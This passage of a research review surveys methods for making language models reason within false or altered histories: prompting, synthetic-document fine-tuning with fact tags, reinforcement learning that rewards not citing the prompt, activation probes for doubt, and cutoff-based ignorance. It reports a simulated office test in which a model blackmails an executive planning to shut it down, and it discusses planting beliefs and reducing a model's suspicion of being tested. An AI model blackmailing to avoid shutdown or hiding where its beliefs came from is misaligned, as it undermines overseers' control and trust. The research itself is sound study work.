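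GPT-5.5 scored highest of six models, at 64.6, and GLM-5.1 scored lowest, at 52.0. Among answers that scored below 60, the most common fault in every model was a *causal gap*, an unsupported link or a missing step. It affected 49% of GPT-5.5's weak answers and 70% of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's. *Premise drift*, in which the answer departs from the supposition, affected 14.5% of GPT-5.5's weak answers and between 30% and 39% of the other models'. These rates are presumably lower across all answers.

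Premise drift is the closest of these faults to a reversion, although it includes other departures from the premise. Long alternate histories seem to go wrong more often in working out the premise's consequences than in losing the premise. For instance, a review might keep Johnson on the PGA Tour and then have LIV collapse by Christmas without explaining why its Saudi funding stopped. That review contains no reversion, but it is poor history, so a scenario test should score the quality of the reasoning separately from reversion.

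One question was what would have happened if the United States had used female combat pilots in the Second World War. The answer predicted a small military effect and a large social one. It scored an average of 5 out of 10, with a low of 3 because it never described an earlier change that would have made the policy possible. A universe context avoids this problem by giving the model Johnson's reasons for refusing.

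Questions about history and society were generally harder than scientific ones. GPT-5.5's process score was 57.4 on history and society and 72.8 on science. When Wang, Du and colleagues prompted it to use a method for causal reasoning, its score rose to 68.3 on history and society but fell to 64.0 on science. The apparent weakness in history may therefore depend partly on the prompt.

### A hardline Kennedy

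In a simulation, the premise plays out over many short decisions. In *From Script to Stage*, Guo, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had language models play the United States and the Soviet Union through the 13 days of the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. In the version meant to reproduce history, the crisis ended peacefully, with relations still tense. When they made President Kennedy take a hard line throughout, small-scale fighting broke out on 23 and 24 October, and the crisis ended in a limited conflict.

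Guo and colleagues also measured how closely the simulated decisions resembled the real ones. They used GPT-5 mini as a judge and, for the two main versions, also used Sentence-BERT, a program that compares the meanings of sentences. They scored some deliberately weakened versions too, but none of these contained a false premise.

| Version | Similarity to history, GPT-5 mini | Similarity to history, Sentence-BERT |
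|---|---|---|
| Full simulation | 72.5 | 53.5 |
| Hardline Kennedy | 66.3 | 50.9 |
| Characters without emotions or specialist knowledge | 63.2 | |
| No director model checking the script | 51.4 | |
| Characters with only an identity label | 42.1 | |

Making Kennedy hardline lowered the first score by 6.2 points, while removing the characters' emotions and specialist knowledge lowered it by 9.3. A badly built simulation also drifts away from history, so a fall in similarity isn't enough to conclude that the models followed the premise. Scores would also vary somewhat between repeated runs of the same version, and a gap of six points means little until a researcher has measured that variation.

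High similarity wouldn't show that the models had reverted, either. Much of the crisis should stay the same with a hardline Kennedy. An American spy plane would still find the missiles, and the Soviet foreign minister would still deny that they exist. A more informative test would score only the decisions that the premise affects, such as the real Kennedy's decision on 20 October to use a naval blockade instead of air strikes.

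The change in outcome is better evidence, but the models may not have produced it alone. Guo and colleagues describe a director model that monitors the simulation and injects a "correction event" when the simulation strays from the script. If the script for the hardline version already included fighting, some of the result came from the script.

### One model for any false fact

In all these studies, the model could treat the false fact as something it had been told to assume. Sutradhar and Roger tried to train a model to treat such facts as its own knowledge. Their method, *prompt-conditioned SDF*, uses a single fine-tuning run on documents about many facts instead of a separate run for each fact.

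Each training example starts with a false fact inside "facts" tags in the system prompt, followed by a document that treats the fact as true. For example, one false fact is that in December 2026 a space probe found that Jupiter's Great Red Spot had vanished, and the document is a wistful farewell to the storm. As before, training computes the loss only on the document.

In ordinary SDF, every document supports the same false world, so the model can lower its loss by storing that world in its weights. With a thousand different facts, the model can also lower its loss by reading the tag and predicting the kind of document that would exist if the tag's contents were true. It can then do the same with a fact it has never seen. To test this, Sutradhar and Roger put a new fact in the tag and otherwise used the model as a normal chatbot.

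Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the bank of false facts, which covers 31 subjects, including astronomy and weather. The main training run used 1,025 of these facts, with about 500 documents for each. Some documents state the fact outright or elaborate on it, while others assume it as background or mention it in passing.

The remaining training data kept the tag from having unwanted effects. Some documents had true facts in the tag, so that the model wouldn't learn to treat the tag as a sign that a fact was false. Other examples paired the original model's own answers with ordinary questions that had no tag, an empty tag or an irrelevant fact. Without this extra material, false beliefs appeared even when there was no tag. On a measure of this leakage, a model trained on documents alone scored 0.56, compared with 0.10 for ordinary SDF.

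### What counts as belief

An answer passed only if it acted on the fact and neither the answer nor the written reasoning named the tag or the prompt as the source. "According to the provided facts, Johnson stayed with the PGA Tour" would fail. The rule is sensible, because a model that cites the prompt is reporting what it was told. But a model that doesn't cite the prompt may still just be following it. In a scenario test, the rule would mostly catch mentions of the prompt in the reasoning, because a magazine preview gives the model little reason to mention it.

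On simple questions about unseen facts, the belief rate for Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, rose from 0.09 before training to 0.65 with 100 training facts. Each further tenfold increase in facts added about ten percentage points, bringing the rate to 0.86 with 10,000. Adding more documents about the same facts increased belief much less. In a smaller experiment with 40 facts, the rate of belief without citation rose from 0.21 with one document per fact to 0.28 with 100 and 0.32 with 500.

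The figures of 0.65 and 0.86 may be slightly too high. In a later comparison, Sutradhar and Roger measured belief without citation on their own unseen facts at about 0.54 after 100 training facts and 0.76 after 4,000, which suggests that the earlier figures include some answers that cited the prompt.

The unseen facts also came from the same generator as the training facts. On 50 facts from two public datasets, including RippleEdits, belief without citation was about 0.16 after training on 100 facts and rose to about 0.6 after training on 4,000.

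The result for a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, is more worrying. After training on 1,000 or 4,000 facts, it acted on the false fact about 90% of the time, but at most 20% of the time without citing the prompt. Researchers would usually want a capable model for long scenarios, and the more capable model here mostly treated the tag as an instruction.

### Where the tag falls short of ordinary SDF

The 8-billion-parameter model came close to models trained on the fact with SDF when it answered questions about consequences or made numerical estimates. In practical tasks, which are more like generating a scenario, it cited the prompt far more often than they did.

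The tag-trained model's false beliefs also gave way more easily than those instilled by ordinary SDF. One test used questions that took the true fact for granted, such as a request for the best ferry routes for seeing New York's skyline when the tag placed the city in the Himalayas. Ordinary SDF did better on this test in every category of fact. In another test, the user asked about the false fact and then objected twice, the second time claiming to have checked authoritative references. On a set of 80 facts, the tag-trained model still asserted the false fact at the end of 47% of conversations, compared with 0.6% for the original model with the same facts in its prompt. Ordinary SDF resisted this kind of pressure better than either.

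Events after the knowledge cutoff were a weak point on every evaluation, which is surprising because nothing in the weights contradicts them. Sutradhar and Roger explain that the model has no knowledge of such an event, so it attributes the fact to the prompt. The model can combine the false fact about Johnson with years of golf reporting, but it may have nothing except the tag for a political announcement in 2026.

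### Rewarding the model for not citing the prompt

To reduce the citations, Sutradhar and Roger added a stage of reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers and training makes the rewarded ones more probable. A judge model gave a reward of 1 to an answer that acted on the false fact without naming its source, and 0 to any other. The model wrote eight answers to each question, and the training compared them with each other:

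advantage = (reward − mean reward of the eight) ÷ standard deviation of the eight rewards

If three of the eight answers pass, for example, each passing answer gets an advantage of about 1.3 and each failing answer about −0.8. Training then makes the passing answers more likely and the failing ones less likely. If all eight cite the prompt, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the question doesn't contribute to training. This is one reason to start from a model that already leaves out the citation some of the time.

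With the extra stage, the model matched ordinary SDF on some evaluations. The stage also let the tag hold longer texts. For unseen facts rewritten as news articles or policy documents, belief without citation rose from about 0.4 to at least 0.69 after reinforcement learning. A researcher could therefore probably put a page about Johnson's decision in the tag instead of a sentence.

However, the reward was almost identical to the main measure of belief. A model can earn the reward by treating the fact as its own knowledge, or by following the prompt but no longer mentioning it. Evaluating with different questions doesn't remove this problem, because a habit of not mentioning the prompt would carry over to them.

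Earlier attempts show that a high belief rate can be misleading. One version gave some credit to answers that referred to the prompt indirectly. Its belief rate reached 0.95, but 78% to 93% of the answers that expressed the belief cited the prompt. In another version, with a higher learning rate, the belief rate reached 1.0 while the model's written reasoning shrank to almost nothing.

### Looking for signs of falsity inside the model

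Because of this, Sutradhar and Roger also examined the model's internal activations. Normally, a model converts only the vector from its last layer into scores for possible next tokens. The *Jacobian lens* estimates which words an earlier layer is pointing towards:

word scores at layer l = U · norm(Jₗhₗ)

Here hₗ is the vector at layer l. The matrix Jₗ approximates how a small change in hₗ would affect the final vector. The norm step rescales the result, and U is the matrix the model normally uses to turn its final vector into word scores. Sutradhar and Roger used this lens to count words such as "false" and "wrong" among the top ten, from a list of 50 English and Chinese terms.

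The researchers took one set of lens readings at the end of the tag, before the model had seen any question. For the original model, the count was 0.534 for false facts and 0.007 for true ones. For the tag-trained model, the counts were almost the same, at 0.013 for false facts and 0.010 for true ones.

This could mean that the model accepts what is in the tag, but the training also weakened the signal elsewhere. For a different set of false statements, placed in the standing instructions without a tag, the original model's count was 1.74 and the trained models' counts were between 0.31 and 0.34. Inside the tag, the trained models' counts fell to 0.01 or less. Some of that drop may therefore have occurred because the trained models are less sensitive to false statements in general. The lens doesn't seem to be the cause, because fitting a new one to each trained model gave similar results.

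If the count measures disbelief, the model should be easier to talk out of facts with higher counts. This was true after reinforcement learning, when the correlation between a fact's count and how often the model held on to it was −0.37. Before that stage, the correlation was 0.03, indistinguishable from zero. The lens is a useful check because the reward didn't directly target it, but a low count shows only that no doubt was visible, which doesn't establish that the model believes the fact.

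Sutradhar and Roger also tried the tag in a simulated office, using the 27-billion-parameter model after reinforcement learning. The model played an email assistant that discovers that an executive is about to shut it down and is having an affair. They counted how often it used the affair as blackmail, with and without a statement that the deployment was real. It did so in 8 of 120 runs with the statement in the tag, 13 with it in the ordinary standing instructions, 20 with it in the user's message and 13 with no statement. The tag had no clear advantage, but the model rarely suspected a test even without the statement, so there was little suspicion to reduce.

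### Choosing between a prompt and training

| | Ordinary prompt | Fact in a trained tag | SDF on one fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work needed for a new event | Write a sentence or a page | The same, after one large training run | Generate documents and fine-tune again |
| Models it works with | Any | Those the researcher can fine-tune | Those the researcher can fine-tune |
| Naming the prompt as the source | Common | Less common, but still frequent in the larger model | Not applicable |
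| Under repeated challenge | Usually gives way | Holds about half the time | Holds best |

An ordinary prompt is probably the best choice for a historian who wants a well-argued alternative season. It works with the most capable models, and the historian can correct the premise in seconds. Whether the model has absorbed the premise doesn't matter for this purpose, but the historian still needs to check the text for causal gaps and details from the real season.

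Stating the false fact in the prompt is a poor test of absorption because the results depend heavily on the instruction around the fact. It is more useful as a comparison for a fine-tuned model. If the fine-tuned model follows the false history no more often than a well-prompted one, the researcher needs to compare how the two respond when challenged.

The tag is most useful for studying many events. Testing 50 false histories would take 50 SDF runs but only one tag-trained model. Tag training also does less damage than SDF to the model's ability to distinguish what is real. So far, it works well only in small models and for events before the cutoff. A researcher could use the tag to try out events and scenario prompts, then run SDF on a sample of them. The sample should include some events that the tag-trained model handled badly, since choosing only the successes would make SDF look more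 reliable than it is.

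## Removing later knowledge instead of adding a false fact

The methods so far all give the model a false statement, but some altered histories require it to lack a true one. A scholar who wants to know how journalists might have covered COVID-19 without the pressures of the time needs text from a model with no knowledge of the disease. Wilkens asks what science fiction might have been without Ursula Le Guin, which requires a model that writes as if her books didn't exist. The COVID-19 example requires only ignorance, because the pandemic still happens, while the Le Guin example also requires a different world in which other writers never read her.

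### Why an absence is hard to train

Researchers can inject Johnson's refusal because a language model can write 40,000 documents that mention it. They can't inject Le Guin's absence this way, because documents from a world that had never heard of her wouldn't mention her. Nobody in that world would write even the sentence "Ursula Le Guin never wrote a novel", since it names her. Almost all real documents already leave her out, so training on more of them would change very little.

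Knowledge of an event also survives in texts that never name it. If a developer deleted every mention of COVID-19 from the training data, the model could still learn that Tokyo held the 2020 Olympics in 2021 and that many office workers started working from home in the spring of 2020.

Scoring is also harder. With the false story about Johnson, a scorer can look for specific details, such as his staying on the PGA Tour. When the altered history only leaves something out, a scenario that follows it can look identical to one that doesn't involve the subject, since neither mentions it. The scorer has to look for something that would have gone differently, such as an Olympics that takes place on time.

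### Covering a pandemic with an older model

The easiest way to get a model with no information about an event is to use one trained before it happened. *The COVID That Wasn't* (Hamilton and Piper, 2022) used a medium-sized GPT-2 from 2018 to write alternative coverage of the pandemic's first months, in order to see what choices the Canadian broadcaster CBC had made in its reporting.

They first fine-tuned GPT-2 on 1,368 CBC articles from before the pandemic, because the original model tended to drift between the styles of CBC, CNN and the BBC. Then they collected 5,082 real CBC articles about COVID-19 from January to May 2020 and had the model write a new article from each headline and subheadline. In two other versions, the prompt also included a description of the disease from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. One version used the May 2020 description for every article,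 and the other used the one on the agency's website when the real article came out.

As a control, the model wrote articles from the headlines of 5,077 CBC stories published between 2010 and 2019. Its articles and the originals had almost the same tone, as measured by a program that scores words as positive or negative. The two sets of scores overlapped by 97.7%, and the model's articles were slightly more positive than CBC's.

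The model's articles about the pandemic were more negative than CBC's, which became more positive from March. Hamilton and Piper measured the difference with Cohen's d, the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation. It was 0.12 with headlines alone and 0.28 with the dated descriptions. Both differences are small. If the scores follow a bell curve, the two sets overlap by about 89% even at a d of 0.28. The model's articles also named countries and other places less often than CBC's, and this difference was larger (d of 0.63). They treated COVID-19 as a kind of flu, favouring words like "strain", "infected" and "sickened", while CBC favoured "crisis", "isolation" and "emergency".

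Hamilton and Piper suggest that CBC's tone may reflect news media's tendency to support the authorities and calm the public in a crisis. The control doesn't establish this, because a random sample of stories from the 2010s contains few about epidemics. GPT-2's text about any outbreak might have been gloomier than CBC's. Headlines about swine flu in 2009 or Ebola in 2014 would have been a closer comparison.

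The real headlines also add later knowledge to the prompt. A headline from April 2020 contains that month's news and an editor's choice of angle, so the experiment tests how a model without knowledge of the pandemic fills in the details. Some of those details were wrong. One generated article described COVID-19 as a coronavirus that had "ravaged South Asia in the last 30 years", and in another a Toronto plant for large appliances grounded Air Canada's flights.

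Hamilton (2023) explains in *Counterfactual Thinking* that a mismatch with the real record can still be useful. If a researcher runs one simulation with a suspected cause and one without it, and only the first resembles reality, the cause becomes more plausible. The COVID-19 study includes only the simulation without editorial pressure. A second model, fine-tuned or instructed to reassure the public, could show whether that pressure moves the articles closer to CBC's.

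Other work with older models has come closer to the real record. Wilkens cites a study by Kozlowski and colleagues in which GPT-3, trained on text up to October 2019, reproduced the partisan differences over COVID-19 policies in 84% of cases. For the Johnson story, any model trained before June 2022 would work, but it would be far less capable than current models.

### Telling a model to forget

Researchers who want to use a newer model have tried instructing it to ignore everything after a certain date. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested such instructions on DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-4o with three sets of questions.

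| What the model should ignore | Example | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| A later fact | Who is the US president, with a cutoff in 2022? | 82.5% |
| A later meaning of a word | What does "TikTok" mean, with a cutoff around 2010? | 70.0% |
| A later event that affected the answer | In what year are the Tokyo Olympics, with a cutoff in 2018? | 19.2% |

The right answer to the Olympics question is 2020, because nobody in 2018 knew that a pandemic would delay the Games. This question is the closest of the three to a scenario test, because it doesn't mention the event the model should ignore. On such questions, the models still gave the real outcome about four times in five.

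Reasoning models did better. With the same instruction, DeepSeek-R1 succeeded on 72% of the questions about indirect effects and OpenAI's o3 on 48%, compared with 14% for GPT-4o.

The wording of the prompt also matters. In *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026) had models restate the cutoff in one sentence and then recall relevant facts with their dates before answering. On questions about indirect effects, this raised GPT-4o's success rate from 50.5% to 66.4%, while asking it to think step by step lowered the rate to 25.1%. These figures aren't comparable with the earlier 14%, because Asai and colleagues kept only questions that all their models answered correctly without a cutoff.

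They suspect that step-by-step reasoning brings up facts from after the cutoff. The reasoning models succeeded anyway, perhaps because they have been trained extensively to reason, while an ordinary model asked to think aloud may mostly recite what it remembers.

Asai and colleagues also asked Llama 3.3 70B whether each of 900 wars, battles and other events had ever occurred, with the cutoff set at the year of the event or up to nine years earlier. The plain instruction worked 72% of the time on average, and the two recall steps raised this to 89.5%. But the correct answer under a cutoff was always "no", so any prompt that made the model more likely to answer "no" would also have raised the score.

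### Knowledge that never appears in the text

A model told to use only knowledge from before a cutoff date can avoid mentioning later events and still benefit from knowing about them. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 477 yes-or-no questions from forecasting tournaments. Nine models were told to use only knowledge from before January 2023 and to give the probability of each event. Some questions had been settled before the earliest of the models' real training cutoffs, so the models had probably seen the answers in training. The others were settled after the latest cutoff.

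The Brier score measures the error of each forecast:

Brier score = (p − y)²

Here p is the predicted probability, and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. If the instruction worked, the models should do about equally well on both sets of questions, but it closed only 48% of the gap. It closed 91% for business questions but 33% for politics and international affairs, perhaps because the training data cover elections and wars so heavily.

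The questions settled later were not much harder. Human forecasters scored 0.232 on the earlier set and 0.243 on the later one. Li and colleagues also compared two models on the same questions from the last quarter of 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data ran to about the end of that year, scored 0.136, while GPT-5.1, with a cutoff in September, scored 0.204. The two models did about equally well on events that happened after both cutoffs.

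Reading the models' reasoning would not have revealed the problem, because more than 98% of it contained no reference to anything after the cutoff. Reasoning models made slightly fewer such references than the others but had a larger gap, 0.097 against 0.067. So although reasoning models are better at choosing the answer that fits an earlier date, their forecasts may still draw more on the real outcome.

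*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) avoids the problem by using only models whose training ended before the events in question. It also warns that larger models are riskier because they memorise more about the world. Newer models may therefore follow the instruction better but also have more later knowledge to suppress.

Suppose a researcher tells a current model that it is May 2022 and asks for a preview of LIV Golf's first season. The model might mention nothing after May and still predict that Dustin Johnson will win the title, even though he had publicly committed to the PGA Tour three months earlier. A search for anachronisms would find none. A better check would compare how often the model picks Johnson with how often a model trained before May 2022 does.

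### Writing as if it were another year

For longer texts, researchers have mostly studied style. Wilkens generated 3,800 opening chapters of novels and used 1,400 of them to test whether a date in the prompt makes a difference. GPT-5 wrote all 1,400 as attempts at prize-worthy literary fiction. For 1,200 of them, the prompt told the model to write as if in a particular year between 2005 and 2016, and for the other 200 it gave no date.

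Wilkens converted each chapter into a vector representing its content and style, then compared chapters in pairs:

cosine similarity = (a · b) ÷ (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

A value of 1 means the vectors a and b point in the same direction. The mean similarity was 0.580 among the dated chapters, 0.581 among the undated ones and 0.580 between the two groups, so the dates had no measurable effect.

This is weak evidence that dates in prompts don't work, because real prize fiction hardly changed over those years either. When Wilkens compared human novels from before and after 2011, the average similarities within the two periods differed by only 0.001, and the similarity between the periods differed by only 0.004, so a model that imitated every year perfectly might have produced the same null result.

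Other features of the design made an effect hard to find. The comparison pooled all twelve years, and the prompts for both groups included an invented author's biography written as if it were 2010, so even the undated chapters had a hint about the period. The similarity measure can detect some differences, since chapters based on the same biography had a mean similarity of 0.71, but it probably wouldn't detect a single smartphone in a chapter supposedly written in 2005.

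Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025), in *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, tried to take a model much further back in time. They gave GPT-4o passages from books published between 1905 and 1914 and asked it to continue them in the same style. A smaller model, trained to estimate when texts were written, most often dated the continuations to the twenty-first century, and providing 20 examples instead of one didn't help. Fine-tuning GPT-4o-mini on about 2,000 passages from the period made the estimated dates of its continuations match those of real books almost exactly.

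Human experts noticed more in another experiment. Underwood and colleagues chose 250 passages on subjects that people understood differently when the passages were written, such as beriberi, a vitamin deficiency that many then blamed on a fungus. They wrote a question for each passage and fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on about 200 question-and-passage pairs at a time, so that it could answer the remaining questions without having seen the original passages. Experts then tried to pick out the real passage from a set that also included three generated answers.

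| Source | Share of experts' choices |
|---|---|
| Real text from 1905–1914 | 56% |
| GPT-4o-mini after fine-tuning | 30% |
| GPT-4o | 10% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 4% |

Random guessing would pick each source 25% of the time. When the experts chose either the real passage or the fine-tuned model's answer, they chose the real passage about 65% of the time. The imitation was quite good, especially for a total cost of $29.50, but experts could still often tell it from the real passage.

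In an earlier version of the test, experts read one text at a time and judged whether someone could plausibly have written it in 1914. They found this difficult, often had to look things up, and agreed only moderately. This difficulty matters for altered histories because they have no genuine documents to compare with the generated ones. A researcher can at least run the comparison on the real period first, to check whether the model can imitate it before altering the history.

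Fine-tuning on old books teaches a model how people wrote in 1910 but doesn't remove what it learned about 1950. Fittschen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Language Models for Diachronic Linguistic Change Discovery*, therefore favour training models from scratch on text from the period.

### Models trained only on old text

A model trained from scratch on old text never learns about later events, provided the text really is old. Underwood and colleagues tested a small model of this kind, GPT-1914, trained on books from 1880 to 1914. It matched the period's style far better than a prompted GPT-4o, but its text made less sense. Training it would have cost about $1,440 at commercial prices.

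Researchers have since built larger ones. The University of Zurich's Ranke-4B is a family of models with 4 billion weights and cutoffs in 1913, 1929, 1933, 1939 and 1946, according to daily.dev. A historian could give the same prompt to the 1929 and 1933 models to look for the effects of the Great Depression, but the comparison wouldn't isolate them because the 1933 model's training data also cover other events from those four years.

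Talkie is larger still, with 13 billion weights. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe training it on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. To measure how surprising later events were given that training, they calculated the model's loss per byte, the same kind of loss used in training, on nearly 5,000 short descriptions of events from *The New York Times*. Surprise rose for events after 1930, especially those in the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off.

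The same measure of surprise could help check whether a model lacks later knowledge. If a description of a later event scores no higher than descriptions of earlier events, the model may have learned about the later event. New vocabulary would also raise the score, so the descriptions would need to use only older words.

Talkie is less capable than an otherwise identical model trained on the modern web with the same amount of computation. Removing questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap on tests of knowledge, and the two models performed similarly on basic language and arithmetic. Much of the remaining difference may come from badly scanned text. In controlled experiments, models trained on ordinary machine transcriptions of old texts learned 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to 70%.

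Levine and colleagues filtered the training data for anachronisms, but some later knowledge still got in. An earlier version of Talkie with 7 billion weights clearly contained knowledge of Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and the New Deal. The 13-billion version contains some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Such leaks can come from misdated documents, or from modern introductions and footnotes in old books. More accurate transcription software can make the leaks worse, because it sometimes inserts modern facts into the text.

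Training Talkie to hold conversations introduced more modern influence. Levine and colleagues started with etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias from the period, but then trained Talkie on conversations with Claude Opus 4.6 and used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge its answers. After this training, the smaller version answered in lists, like a modern web article. For scenarios that don't require conversation, the version without this training is probably safer.

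Even a model with no leaks would give a partial picture of its period, because it learns only from texts that were published and preserved. In *Kirekesztő, rasszista és szexista lett a levéltári anyagokon betanított mesterséges intelligencia* (2026), the Hungarian history magazine Múlt-kor reported on an analysis by Jacob Polay, Chloë Farr and Jessica Jack that found serious methodological and historical distortions in Talkie. The headline describes the model as exclusionary, racist and sexist. Some of this presumably reflects attitudes that were common in print at the time. If a historian asks Talkie how ordinary people would have reacted to an altered event, the answer will lean towards the views of those who got published.

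### Unlearning, or starting without the knowledge

*Unlearning* is meant to remove selected knowledge from a model that has already been trained, whereas a cutoff date excludes everything after it. According to Wilkens, Ronen Eldan and Mark Russinovich reported in 2023 that they had effectively erased knowledge of Harry Potter from a model with 7 billion weights in about one hour on a single graphics processor.

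An altered history needs more than that, because the model should write as if it had never learned the material. In 2024, Maini and colleagues published TOFU, a benchmark for this, and found that no existing method met the standard. Wilkens still cited that result in June 2026 and concluded that unlearning was not yet thorough enough for a clean counterfactual. Underwood and colleagues also doubt that unlearning would be an easier way to simulate a past period than training from scratch, since it would have to erase a whole social context and not just one fact.

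A scenario test would be a demanding check on any unlearning method. For example, a researcher could ask the model for a history of children's publishing around 2000. As in the Joyce example, the text might never mention Harry Potter but still describe midnight queues outside bookshops and a boom in long fantasy novels.

Removing a writer from the training data has a similar problem. If a researcher leaves out Le Guin's books, the data still contain reviews of them and novels by people she influenced. To remove those novels too, the researcher would have to know whom she influenced, which the experiment is supposed to find out.

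Adding knowledge to a model that lacks it may be easier than removing it. Underwood and colleagues suggest fine-tuning models with and without the works of a particular group of writers and comparing the results. Their example is the New Woman novel, which may have changed attitudes to marriage in the early twentieth century. For Le Guin, a researcher could train a model only on text from before her first novel, then fine-tune one copy on her books and another on an equal amount of other fiction from the same years. Neither copy would be trained on fiction from the later decades, when other authors responded to her, so the comparison would measure the direct effect of her books on the model's writing but not her effect on the genre.

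## How far implanted facts reach and how well they hold

Most studies have used their own facts and questions to test one or two ways of changing a model, so their scores are hard to compare. Slocum and colleagues tried prompting, AlphaEdit and SDF on the same 24 facts, mostly in Llama 3.3 70B. They measured what they call *belief depth*: whether the model uses the fact outside its original subject, whether it keeps the fact when challenged, and whether its activations for the fact resemble those for things it learned in original training. A scenario test mostly measures the first of these, but results on the other two help explain why some scenarios revert to the true history.

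### Turning a story into edits

SDF and prompting can both use a universe context as written, but AlphaEdit can't because each of its edits links one subject to one object. Slocum and colleagues therefore split the universe context into single-sentence claims, one for each clause, and had Claude 4 Sonnet rewrite each claim as an edit.

The Kansas vote shows why this was difficult. The sentence "The amendment passed by 52% to 48%" doesn't identify the amendment, so the model can't connect it with the other edits about Kansas. Adding the state, year and topic solves that, but AlphaEdit takes its key from the activations at the subject's last token, which also carry information about all the words before it. The more context a sentence contains, the less specific the edit is to the amendment. Writing many more versions of each edit brought no consistent improvement.

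AlphaEdit's results in this comparison are therefore poor partly because it is poorly suited to the task. Anyone who wants to edit an altered history into a model will have the same problem.

### From the oven to the maintenance budget

To see how far a fact reaches, Slocum and colleagues used three kinds of request. For the claim that cakes bake at 450°F, they looked like this:

| Test | What the model has to do | Example |
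|---|---|---|
| Downstream tasks | Complete a practical job in which the fact matters | Write the software for a smart oven |
| Causal implications | Answer a question about a consequence, when the question never mentions the fact | Describe temperature-related safety rules for a commercial bakery |
| Fermi estimates | Work out a rough figure that would be different if the fact were true | Estimate what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment |

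The maintenance estimate needs the longest chain of reasoning. Hotter ovens wear out sooner, so bakeries repair and replace them more often, and the budget goes up.

Prompted and fine-tuned models both used the false facts in all three tests, while AlphaEdit mostly failed. In the practical tasks, the prompted and fine-tuned models did well on all but the egregious falsehoods. This is more impressive for SDF, because a list of software tools and requirements looks nothing like the news articles and textbook passages in its training set. Some implanted facts also affected answers on distantly related topics. The model trained on inverse-cube gravity, for example, changed its estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. The fine-tuned models also gave the false answers equally often when asked in Spanish, Russian, Arabic or Korean, although every training document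 was in English.

Stating a fact in the prompt did not reliably increase belief in it when the model had already been fine-tuned on that fact, and it lowered belief in egregious facts. Researchers testing a fine-tuned model therefore have little reason to repeat the false history in the scenario prompt.

### Mentioning a fact without using it

One of the Fermi estimates suggests that a model can cite a false fact without letting it affect the answer. The request was for the yearly tuition revenue of graduate programmes in the northeastern United States that combine behavioural psychology with quantitative finance. In the false world, Elena Marconi's theory about Fibonacci ratios has changed how trading firms work, so such programmes should be in greater demand. The three models made these assumptions:

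| | Prompt | AlphaEdit | SDF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programmes | 23 | 17 | 14 |
| Students per programme | 20 | 25 | 68 |
| Tuition per student | $50,000 | $55,000 | $64,350 |
| Tuition revenue | $23.0 million | $23.4 million | $61.3 million |

The prompted model gave the theory as a reason for growing interest in the field, but its figure was almost the same as that of the edited model, which never mentioned the theory. Only the fine-tuned model's figure was much higher. Each model answered only once, and a second attempt might have produced quite different numbers. But a judge model that looks for details from the false account would probably conclude that the prompted model used the theory, although there is no sign that the theory changed its figures.

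Similarly, a review of LIV Golf's first season may open by praising Johnson for staying with the PGA Tour, then describe the rest of the season exactly as it happened. When a scenario contains numbers or results, comparing them with the unmodified model's over many runs would be better than looking for mentions of the false event.

The judge's instructions could also lead it to miss a contradiction of this kind. For practical tasks and Fermi estimates, Slocum and colleagues told the judge to choose the dominant account when only less important details fit the other. That makes sense for a maintenance budget, but in a season review the judge might dismiss Johnson's win in October as a minor detail and record that the text follows the false history.

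The method could also make a fact's reach look shorter than it is, because the fine-tuned models learned the facts from documents that began with a fixed tag, and the test questions had no tag. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) omits the tag from its own training documents on the grounds that training with it partly suppresses the facts when the tag is absent. A known drawback is that a model trained without the tag or the ordinary web pages can identify the injected fact slightly more easily when asked about its own beliefs. A scan of all the outputs in that study found no clear case of a model expressing suspicion that a fact had been injected.

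The tag may therefore be why some scenarios leave the event out. A researcher could check by training two models on the same documents, one with the tag and one without, and comparing how often each omits the event.

### Facts that settle an answer and facts that only colour it

*Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* found that implanted facts had a much shorter reach. It used SDF on three subjects: factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis. The documents changed the sentiment of the models' answers to directly related questions, but they didn't change the answers to loosely related ones or the models' behaviour on separate tasks. The political conversations did change behaviour on separate tasks, though their effects faded with distance.

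The two studies tested different uses of the injected facts, which may explain why this result seems to contradict the oven results. Software for a smart oven needs a temperature, and the false fact supplies one. Facts about factory farming don't settle what tone a model should take on a related subject, so the model can accept all of them and still answer as it did before. Slocum and colleagues also chose tasks in which the false fact was relevant, and excluded ambiguous answers from some of their scores.

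For an altered history, then, whether a text needs the implanted fact may matter more than how close its subject is to that fact. A preview of LIV's 2023 season should not call Johnson the defending champion, even if it has little to do with his decision in June. But the false history might also change a text's mood, for instance by making fans of the PGA Tour fonder of him. On this evidence, a fine-tuned model is more likely to get the champion right than the mood. A researcher could score the two separately, since a story may never revert to the real facts and still describe how people felt in the real 2022.

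### Warnings, arguments and search results

Slocum and colleagues next put the injected facts under pressure. Their printed transcripts use the false story that the Kansas amendment passed.

One test, similar to one by Wang and colleagues, gave the model a warning that its training had included something false and an instruction to reason from first principles. The fine-tuned model still answered that the amendment had passed. The model with the false account in its prompt now answered that voters had defeated the amendment. The edited model replied that it was "not bound by any finetuning" and also gave the real result. Across all the facts, the warning lowered belief only slightly in fine-tuned models but substantially in prompted ones.

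The warning challenges implanted historical facts less than implanted physical ones, because reasoning from first principles can establish that an inverse-cube law of gravity would make orbits unstable but can't establish how Kansas voted.

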